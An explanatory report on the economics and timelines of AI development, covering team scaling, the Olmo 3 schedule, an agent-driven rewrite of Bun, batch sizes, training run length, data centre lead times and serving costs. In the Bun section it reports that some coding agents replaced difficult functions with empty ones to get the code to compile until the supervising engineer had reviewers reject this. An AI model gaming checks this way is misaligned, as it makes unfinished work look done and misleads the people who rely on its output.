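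Simulations have modelled both effects together. *Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999) found that adding people to a late project always raises its cost, but delays it only if enough of its tasks must be done in sequence. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) found that turnover, hiring and the time newcomers take to settle in can raise a project's cost and duration by 40% or more. A simulation can show which conditions matter, but its numbers depend on its assumptions.

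Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues later studied public records of software projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). They started with more than 125 million collections of code and discarded almost 99% of them because they were copies, inactive or the work of one person. From the rest, they chose 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Doubling team size was associated with a 22–30% fall in output per member, if the pattern of collaboration stayed the same. Total output therefore rose by only 40–56%, and a team would have to grow three- to fourfold to double its output.

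The next table applies this loss to the 7 divisible months of the invented project, assuming that it is the same for every doubling.

| Staff | Schedule without the loss | Schedule with the loss | Wage bill with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 months | 12 months | $8 million |
| 40 | 8.5 months | 9.5–10 months | $13 million |
| 200 | 5.7 months | 6.6–7.3 months | $44–49 million |

These figures are only a rough guide. Gote and colleagues measured output by the amount of code changed, which is a poor measure of the value of the work, and many of the contributors were volunteers who came and went. The study also compared teams of different sizes rather than tracking late projects that added people. It therefore supports the claim that larger teams are less productive per person but does not test Brooks's law.

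*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), by contrast, argues that output in open-source projects can grow faster than the team. The choice of projects may explain part of the disagreement, since a random sample of GitHub consists mostly of tiny teams, while a sample of popular projects contains large ones. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports that output also grew faster than team size in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect weakened above ten people. Productivity was highest when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally.

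The software that extracts the data can also matter. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) used four extraction tools to repeat three influential studies based on such records. The conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the result of the third could change with the tool used.

For any team of more than about ten people, it is safe to assume that output will grow more slowly than headcount. Whether adding people would delay a project depends on how much of the remaining work can be divided among them, so a manager should estimate that before deciding, and should add people early.

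### Why AI research is harder to divide

Researchers often cannot list their steps in advance, because the result of one experiment determines which one to run next. The invented project has two months to choose its recipe. A trial that uses 1% of the pre-training computation takes about 10,000 chip-hours, or a week on 64 chips, so the project has time for about eight rounds of trials, including some time to study the results. Ten times as many researchers could think of ten times as many trials for each round, but would still have only eight rounds. They would also need 640 chips, because ten trials on the original 64 would take ten weeks.

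Queues form well before the chips are fully booked. If researchers submit trials at random times and the trials vary randomly in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single cluster that runs one trial at a time:

time from request to result = average running time ÷ (1 − share of time the chips are busy)

The result of a one-week trial arrives after two weeks on average if the chips are busy half the time, after five weeks if they are busy 80% of the time, and after ten weeks at 90%. If each researcher keeps the chips busy for a tenth of the time, hiring a ninth researcher doubles everyone's average wait for a result, from five weeks to ten. Shorter waits require idle chips, which conflicts with the need to use expensive hardware fully. At the prices used for the invented project, owning chips is cheaper than renting them only if they are busy more than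 86% of the time, and at that level the result of a one-week trial takes seven weeks to arrive on average.

Researchers who work at the same time test some of the same ideas. Suppose ten people each pick one of 20 promising ideas at random, without telling each other. On average, they cover eight ideas. Twenty people cover about 13, so doubling the staff raises the number of ideas tested by 60%. The overlap is probably larger in practice, since colleagues read the same papers and favour the same ideas. This duplication is one reason for the parallelisation penalty in the formula for research effort. A shared list of who is testing what avoids much of it.

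A team can shorten slow experiments by making them smaller. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues designed a set of tests that can reveal differences in the quality of training text even with very small models. Their largest experiments of this kind trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At 30% utilisation, 64 chips can finish one in nine hours. The team also made the research easier to divide by having people test individual sources of text separately and testing only the combined mixtures centrally. However, results from a small model may not hold for a large one, as the work on improvements that need scale suggests.

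### The Olmo 3 timeline

Little of a training schedule depends on the size of the staff. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues give the length of most stages. Post-training took nine days, and subtracting its other stages leaves two days for preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

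| Stage | Chips | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first part | 512 | 9.5 | More chips, fewer faults |
| Pre-training, second part | 1,024 | 35 | Fewer faults |
| Mid-training | Two runs on 512 each | 1.5 | Faster evaluation |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | 1 | Faster evaluation |
| Training on demonstrations | Four runs on 256 each | 2 | Faster evaluation |
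| Preference training | 64 per run | About 2 | A more stable cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 5 | A more stable cluster |

Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so all the stages lie on the critical path. The team saved time within stages by running alternatives in parallel. For the demonstrations, it tried four learning rates (the size of the parameter adjustments) at once, which took 36 hours. Running them one after another on the same 256 chips would have taken six days.

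When pre-training was going well, each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,024 chips need 32 days for 5.5 trillion tokens, but the run used the equivalent of 40 days on 1,024 chips. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems therefore added about eight days. In post-training, an unstable cluster stretched preference training from 18 hours to several days and added at least a day to reinforcement learning.

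Better infrastructure work could therefore have saved about ten of the 56 days. That work takes a few people who can prevent faults or fix them quickly, and doubling the rest of the team would not have helped. Having all 1,024 chips from the beginning would have saved almost five days. Intentionally or not, the team also saved at least two and a half days by stopping at 5.5 trillion tokens, although it had set up the learning rate for 5.93 trillion.

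Most of the work that people could have divided came before the 56 days. The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Ettinger and colleagues do not report how long that took. After the first release, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Because the team released a good model first, the initial release did not have to wait for those three weeks of training.

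### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI agents have since done large software projects far faster than Brooks's argument implies. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising about 64 Claude agents at peak, converted Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, compared with $1.2 million for three engineers at $400,000 each. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project favorably, but the code and its history are public.

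Automatic checks made this speed possible. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and because the tests were written in TypeScript, they worked just as well for the Rust version. Willison (2026) considers this test suite the crucial factor. Rust's compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine, also detects many errors automatically. It listed about 16,000, which the agents divided among themselves.

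The work was also unusually easy to split up. The old program had 1,448 files, and the agents could translate most of them separately because the design stayed the same. The planning, which Brooks gives a third of the schedule, had in effect been done years before. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had Claude write down the rules, and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. A team of 64 people would have had 2,016 pairs who might need to talk. The agents instead followed the written rules, while one person watched for problems and changed the instructions.

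The agents still had coordination problems. Two minutes into the main run, they started issuing commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved changes. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get the program to compile, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. A slow disk also froze the work for minutes at a time, much as a shared cluster delays researchers.

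In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says the parallel rewriting took about two days and the compiler errors about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to getting the tests to pass and cleaning up the code, so testing took at least half of the schedule, the share Brooks recommended, even though everything happened much faster.

The release took far longer than the rewrite. After merging the new code on 14 May, the team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed. Anthropic's coding assistant used the new version from 17 June, but on 8 July other users could get it only as a preview. When Willison (2026) checked on 19 July, the latest regular release was still the old version. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the rewrite had taken.

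Agents can also build new software quickly, though not as quickly as they converted Bun. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built from scratch in five months using Codex, the company's coding agent. The product had about a million lines of code, roughly as many as the Bun agents added in 11 days. The comparison is loose because the projects used different models, but a team building a new product has to decide what the product should do and has no finished program to check it against. Each engineer completed an average of 3.5 sets of changes a day, and OpenAI reports that the rate rose over time.

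Both cases fit Brooks's reasoning better than they seem to, because he argued that communication and training slow large teams, and these projects got the output of a large team from very few people. They do invalidate any estimate of calendar time that divides lines of code by the number of programmers.

### What agents leave on the critical path

If agents let the invented project's 20 people do all the divisible steps ten times as fast, the schedule falls from 12 months to 5.7, the same as with 200 people but without the extra salaries or the losses that come with a large team. Preparing the training software is the step most like the Bun rewrite. Producing expert examples will speed up less, because their value comes from the hours specialists put into them.

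The experiments, pre-training and post-training still take 5 months, because their length depends on chips and on the minimum length of a training run. Agents could suggest better experiments, so the team needs fewer rounds, but if they mainly suggest more experiments, the queue for chips gets longer. A tenfold gain is also optimistic for the 3 months of evaluation and release. For Bun, agents shortened this part least, even though the program had a million checks. A language model has no comparable test of whether it is ready.

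## How long training runs, chips and buildings take

Pre-training for the invented project takes 31 days on 1,024 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The schedule allows 41 days because it assumes 30% utilisation. With 4,096 chips, pre-training would take 8 days at the same cost if time fell in proportion to the number of chips, but real runs speed up by less than that.

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the parameters, average their results and apply the average. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until the current one finishes. With batches of 10 million tokens, the hypothetical run takes 600,000 steps of about 4.4 seconds each.

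If 4,096 chips share the same batch, each processes a quarter as much text, and the arithmetic takes 1.1 seconds. The averaging does not get faster. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however many copies there are. For 30 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that is 120 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed in the K2 Team's cluster. So if every chip works with the whole model, the run takes at least 17 days.

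Developers can reduce this traffic by dividing the model among several chips, so that each exchanges numbers for only part of it. But those chips must then pass intermediate results to each other at every layer, or successive stage of the model's calculation. Giving the chips more text per step is simpler. Batches of 40 million tokens would keep 4,096 chips busy for 4.4 seconds, and the run would need only a quarter as many steps if each step achieved four times as much.

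### When larger batches stop helping

A small batch is a poor sample of the whole training text, so the adjustment computed from it is partly random. A larger batch averages out some of the randomness, which makes a bigger adjustment safe. Once little randomness is left, two different batches would produce almost the same adjustment, so doubling the batch mostly wastes computation.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the most that one step can improve the model with a batch of size B:

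improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise, the noise scale, measures how much the suggested adjustment varies between examples, relative to its average. When B equals B_noise, a step achieves half of what it could achieve with an unlimited batch. Over a whole run, this leads to two relations for reaching a given quality:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

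S_min is the minimum number of steps a run needs, with batches of unlimited size, and E_min is the minimum amount of text it needs, with very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum text. With batches four times as large, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and 5 times the minimum text. Compared with a run at B_crit, that is 37.5% fewer steps but 2.5 times the computation.

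The next table applies these relations to the invented run, with batch size proportional to the number of chips. Costs assume 40% utilisation and $2.74 per chip-hour.

| Chips | Batch (tokens) | Days with no loss | If B_crit is 10 million | If B_crit is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 million | 31 | 31 days, $2.1 million | 31 days, $2.1 million |
| 4,096 | 40 million | 8 | 19 days, $5.2 million | 10 days, $2.6 million |
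| 16,384 | 160 million | 2 | 16 days, $18 million | 5 days, $4.9 million |

If the critical batch size is 10 million tokens, the run will take at least 15 days, however many chips the developer uses. If it is 100 million, 4,096 chips can finish the run in close to the ideal 8 days, so the developer needs to know which figure is more accurate.

### Newer measurements

The evidence favours the higher figure. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text but hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula based on this result, which gives a critical batch size of about 23 million tokens for a run of 6 trillion tokens.

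The figure of 23 million tokens is not directly comparable with McCandlish and colleagues' B_crit. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the point where a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. In the 2018 relations, a run reaches that point at about a fifth of B_crit, so 23 million tokens by the newer definition correspond to more than 100 million by the older one. Definitions alone can therefore explain a fivefold difference between two published critical batch sizes. The 23 million figure is also a long extrapolation from small runs.

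In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues directly measured the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at a batch of about 17 million tokens. The exact value depends on how much worsening counts as noticeable, a threshold they chose arbitrarily.

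For the invented project, about 1,700 chips and batches of 17 million tokens would cut pre-training to roughly 18 days with little waste. Testing five batch sizes at one point in training would cost less than $5,000, since each trial of 2 billion tokens would cost about $900 at 30% utilisation.

Merrill and colleagues also found a way to use large batches without harming the early part of a run. They started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the limit rose. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better loss.

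The idea of a critical batch size has held up better than the 2018 method of predicting it. McCandlish and colleagues tested the noise scale on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. But its predictions for the two language models were too low by several orders of magnitude. A likely reason is that the derivation assumes a simpler training method than language-model developers use.

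The relations are also in dispute. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026), they imply that a batch of one example makes the best use of text, whereas in practice the best batch size grows with the amount of text. Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of 11 million tokens for the invented run, while an older formula from DeepSeek gives 53 million. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also finds that the 2018 relation fails under a common modern learning-rate schedule, and that an intermediate batch size needs the least text. Shrinking the batch therefore stops saving money at some point, contrary to what the 2018 relations suggest. All these studies find diminishing returns from very large batches, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still uses the theory as a rough guide to where they begin.

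### Faster reinforcement learning on the same chips

In reinforcement learning, larger batches can save time even without extra chips, because a chip that works on many attempts at once spends less time waiting for memory. According to *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger batch saves time only if it increases the speed at which attempts are processed by more than it increases the number of attempts the model needs.

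One team trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on mathematics problems. With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, the model learned about as much from each attempt regardless of batch size, and the best setting reached the target score in 29% less time than the baseline. With 2,048 or more problems per batch, this pattern no longer held. The gain also depended on raising the learning rate along with the batch size. When the team doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts and took longer overall.

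### Limits for the largest runs

Even with a perfect network, every step would have some delay (latency), because the text must pass through the layers in order and the corrections must pass back through them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each multiplication of large tables of numbers takes at least about 9 microseconds, including the time for the network to deliver the result. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 such multiplications in a row, or 3.6 milliseconds per step. Over 600,000 steps, this adds up to 36 minutes, which hardly matters for the invented project.

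Larger models need more training text, and if the useful batch size grows more slowly than the text, the number of training steps keeps rising. For three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because the chips can't exchange data fast enough. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency alone would make a run last longer than three months.

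The first limit is about 40 times the computation used for Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 onward, they will reach it in late 2027. But the estimate depends heavily on the batch size. In the simplified version of the calculation, the limit rises with the square of the batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually set at 4 million tokens. Using the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured would raise the limit about 18-fold. The calculation also assumes that chips never fail, and failures would lower the limit.

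### Hardware faults

A fault in one chip or cable usually stops all the other chips, because each training step needs results from all of them. The run must then restart from a saved copy. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites Meta's logbook for OPT, an early large language model. Meta couldn't train on 128 servers for more than one or two days before a failure forced staff to step in.

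The invented project's 1,024 chips also fill 128 servers. Suppose a fault occurs every day and a half and delays the run by an hour. Over 31 days, the project loses 21 hours, or about 3% of the run. With four times as many servers, faults come four times as often, but the run is ideally a quarter as long. There are still about 21 faults, so the project still loses 21 hours, which is 11% of an 8-day run. Adding chips doesn't reduce the lost time, but quicker restarts and spare servers do.

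OPT is an old example, and newer clusters may be more reliable. But the Olmo 3 team still lost about eight days of pre-training to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, so a schedule that doesn't allow for faults is too optimistic.

### The longest run worth doing

A developer short of chips could also let a run continue for a year or more. But chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, and a competitor who starts later can overtake it. Sevilla and colleagues use this to estimate an upper limit. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and deadline, and the effective computing power that the budget buys grows at a continuous rate g. Once the run starts, its chips and methods stay the same. If it starts at time S and ends at the deadline T, the result is proportional to

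e^(g × S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor but lowers the second. Their product is largest when the run starts 1/g before the deadline (T − S = 1/g). For fourfold yearly growth, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, so the best run length is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

Small departures from the optimal run length make little difference. A run of either 6 or 12 months would achieve 94% as much as one of the optimal length, a 3-month run 67%, and a two-year run less than half. Developers therefore give up little by choosing a slightly shorter run, which leaves them freer to change plans.

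Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, which together give a limit of 8.6 months. The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was fourfold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which would lower the limit to 7.1 months. Rates from 1.5-fold to tenfold give limits from 17 months down to less than 5.

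Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to stop getting longer around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once they stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster to keep computation growing at the same rate.

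Developers do not seem to choose the length of their runs this way, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs and found that the average run used chips two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Developers could often have got more computation per dollar by training for longer. The longest run took six months, which is within most of the proposed upper limits, but many other theories would also predict that. Commenting on the study, a member of Epoch AI said that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. That would explain why they stop well before the limit.

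The theory fits rented chips least well, because a developer can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many at once. For a small run, the limit on batch size then matters more than 1/g. But if the invented project waited a year for better methods, it would save at most $2.5 million on pre-training and spend $8 million paying its 20 staff.

### Waiting for chips

All these calculations assume the chips are available. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long developers wait for computing power, depending on how much they need.

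| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

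A tenfold increase in the computing power needed adds about a year on average. When a chip factory is upgraded, the manufacturing equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and reducing the share of faulty chips takes more time. Memory chips aren't in the table, but their makers also need specialised equipment and factories, so extra memory probably takes about as long.

The first row was out of date by early 2026 because of the shortage of rented chips that SemiAnalysis found. The invented project can avoid most of this risk by reserving its 1,024 chips on the first day, since pre-training doesn't start until month 6. If the team looks for chips only when the recipe is ready and then has to wait three months, the delay costs $2 million in staff pay, about as much as the run itself.

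### Waiting for buildings and power

The best-known fast project is Colossus, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis to train Grok 3. It was ready in 122 days, while a data centre of that kind typically takes one to two years. According to Epoch AI, Colossus reached 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and the equivalent of 200,000 in February 2025.

Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) found that the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The figures come from permits, company statements and satellite images, which show land clearing and cooling equipment. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior,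 install the servers and connect the network.

Epoch AI forecast that Amazon's New Carlisle site, Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would each pass one gigawatt between January and July 2026. By about the middle of the year, according to Epoch AI, the computing equipment drew 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, 1,246 at Colossus 2, 676 at Prometheus and 824 at Abilene. A whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much, mainly because of cooling. By that estimate, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were well above one gigawatt and Abilene was just above it, but Prometheus, which was forecast to pass it in May, was at about 880 megawatts.

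For most builders, getting power takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, but the average wait for power is four years. Building faster doesn't save time if the finished building then waits two years for power. This is one reason companies plan some of the largest sites in the Midwest and the South, where power is easier to get (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*).

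The leading AI companies choose such sites, so they can build faster than the national average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies also open them in stages, so a site's announced total capacity is a poor guide to how much a developer can use next year. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the first part of Microsoft's Fairwater site to open 18 months before the last.

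Plans can also change after construction starts. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and local opposition to a site in Michigan.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that these waits would slow the growth of computing power. The largest sites show no sign of a slowdown so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for power every ten months. But sites that opened in 2026 result from decisions made one to three years earlier, so a slowdown could take time to appear.

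### What money can speed up

No amount of money will build a new chip factory in a year, but a company can pay for a place in the queue or for the use of an existing site. Anthropic has done both. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of deals between May and October 2026 that give the company access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX owns the chips, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus, which opened two years earlier. Anthropic thus avoided the construction time, but for the industry as a whole, such a deal only moves existing capacity between users.

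At the contract prices Cape Fear Advisors found, renting 100 megawatts of capacity for six months costs about $2 billion on a short contract, but $0.5–0.9 billion at five-year rates. A company that rents at the short-term price while it waits for its own site therefore pays an extra $1.1–1.5 billion to start six months earlier. That may be worthwhile if it has more customers than it can serve. Anthropic earned slightly more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, though this average doesn't show what an extra megawatt would earn.

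Committing to capacity years ahead is the cheaper way to get it early. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $750 billion, mostly because they cover different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $475 billion as a minimum for purchases from cloud providers and $750 billion as a maximum that also includes leased chips. Forlini gives $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

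Forlini separately reports $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres that partners will build and manage for Anthropic. If the other total includes none of this rent, the two add up to $667–692 billion, still at least $58 billion below Kahn's maximum. Anyone quoting one of these totals should say whether it includes leases and whether it is a minimum or a maximum. None is a yearly cost, since the contracts last from one to 20 years.

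Long commitments shift risk to the buyer. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 2% of the smallest total for Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic also warns investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI products themselves, could put their own needs for computing power first.

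## Pricing deployment

A released model costs its owner money for every token it reads or writes. Serving takes two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model needs 60 billion FLOP per token. Serving 18 trillion tokens would take as much computation as pre-training did. A million users, each using 2,000 tokens a day, would take 25 years to reach that total.

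The same computation costs much more in deployment than in training. At the 92 cents per million tokens calculated for synthetic text, generating 18 trillion tokens costs $16.6 million, six times as much as pre-training. That price assumes the chips reach 5% of their peak speed, compared with 30% in training. The actual figure depends on how the operator runs the service.

### Memory, waiting and idle chips

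As in reinforcement learning, a chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each new token. At 16 bits each, that is 60 gigabytes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that an H100 can read about 2.5 terabytes per second in practice, so each token takes at least 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. But once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for many requests at the same time. For one chip and short texts, Erdil's formula is:

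time per token = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ arithmetic speed)

The next table applies it to the invented model at $2.74 per chip-hour.

| Requests sharing the chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | $18.45 |
| 10 | 41 | $1.85 |
| 100 | 41 | $0.18 |
| 280 | 41 | $0.07 |
| 560 | 21 | $0.07 |

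Extra users cost almost nothing to serve up to about 280 requests. Beyond that, adding more makes everyone wait longer and saves the operator nothing. The 92 cents corresponds to about 20 requests per chip.

Sharing a chip is less effective when conversations are long, because the chip also has to store and read data on each conversation, called the KV cache. If the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 2.5 gigabytes, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for only eight such conversations beside the model. A million tokens then cost $3.07. If eight chips split one copy of the model, they have room for 232 conversations and the cost falls to 85 cents, not counting network delays.

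The number of operations a model performs can be a poor guide to the cost of serving it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about half as many as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Yet Erdil calculates that, at $2 per chip-hour and similar speeds, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens to serve, compared with $0.27 for the Llama model. When hundreds of requests share the chips, nearly every part of DeepSeek-V3 is active for at least one of them, so the chips have to read almost all of its 671 billion parameters.

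Faster output also costs more. An operator can split the model among more chips so that each reads less, but the chips then have to exchange results in every layer, and at some point the delays outweigh the gain. Erdil finds that adding layers slows a model down more than widening them does. This may help explain a result in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025), where some smaller models responded more slowly than larger ones. Operators can avoid much of the delay by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Erdil estimates that drafting doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B for 12% more money.

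Idle chips can affect the cost per token more than any of these factors. A server with eight H100s costs $192,000 a year at $2.74 per chip-hour, whether or not anyone uses it. In the example with long conversations, it could generate about 620 million tokens a day. If users want only 100 million, the cost per million rises from 85 cents to $5.26. An organisation with so little traffic will often spend less by paying a provider by the token, even though the price includes the provider's margin.

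### Reasoning and agents

Providers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, because a chip can process a whole input text at once. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in early July 2026. An earlier lightweight model cost $0.20 and $1.25 respectively.

The text a user sees may account for only a small part of the bill. If a reasoning model writes 3,000 tokens of intermediate steps before a 300-token answer, the output costs 11 times as much as the answer alone. Agents also increase the input, because they call the model many times and usually send the whole history with each call. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes 2.55 million input tokens in total. At GPT-5.5's price, those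 input tokens cost $12.75. Providers can reduce this by storing the results for text they have already processed (caching). If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to $1.73.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use on 500 programming tasks with eight models, most of them from 2025. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

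### Paying for training or for serving

The choice of model size looks different once serving is in the budget. The equal-quality plan with 43 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens costs 29% less to train than the original plan, but 43% more per token to serve. With N₁ and D₁ for the parameters and training tokens of the original plan, and N₂ and D₂ for the larger model, the two plans use equal computation when the number of tokens served is:

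3 × (N₁ × D₁ − N₂ × D₂) ÷ (N₂ − N₁)

This comes to about 12 trillion tokens. If the developer expects to serve more than that, the larger model loses.

In dollars, the larger model loses its advantage much sooner. It saves $0.8 million on training but costs 40 cents more for every million tokens served, so the saving is gone after 2 trillion tokens. A million users at 2,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in less than three years, but would take 16 years to reach 12 trillion. If the developer also has to pay 92 cents per million tokens for the training text, the larger model saves another $2.8 million and stays cheaper overall until it has served about 9 trillion tokens.

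A developer who expects heavy use could instead train a smaller model on more text. Under the scaling law, a model with 20 billion parameters needs about 22 trillion tokens of text to reach the same quality. Training then costs $3.9 million more than in the original plan, but serving costs a third less, so the smaller model pays for itself after serving about 13 trillion tokens, if the text is free. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) made the general case that as expected use grows, the cheapest choice shifts towards smaller models with longer training. But it also found that the usual way of fitting the law exaggerates the benefit of extra text in very long runs, so the 20-billion-parameter model might need more than 22 trillion tokens.

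### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of capability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines test results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a whole test. It then estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a given score fell.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
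|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The programming result is consistent with no fall in price. The rates apply only to models that offered a better score or a lower price than every earlier model. With all models included, prices fell roughly half as fast. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, a 1.3-fold fall to better hardware, and the rest to competition. Tadepalli points out that the threefold figure is close to estimates of efficiency gains in training.

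Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall were much higher. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score, and that the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year. Those figures are prices per token, so they don't account for the growing number of tokens that newer models use. The cost of the whole task is a better measure for budgeting.

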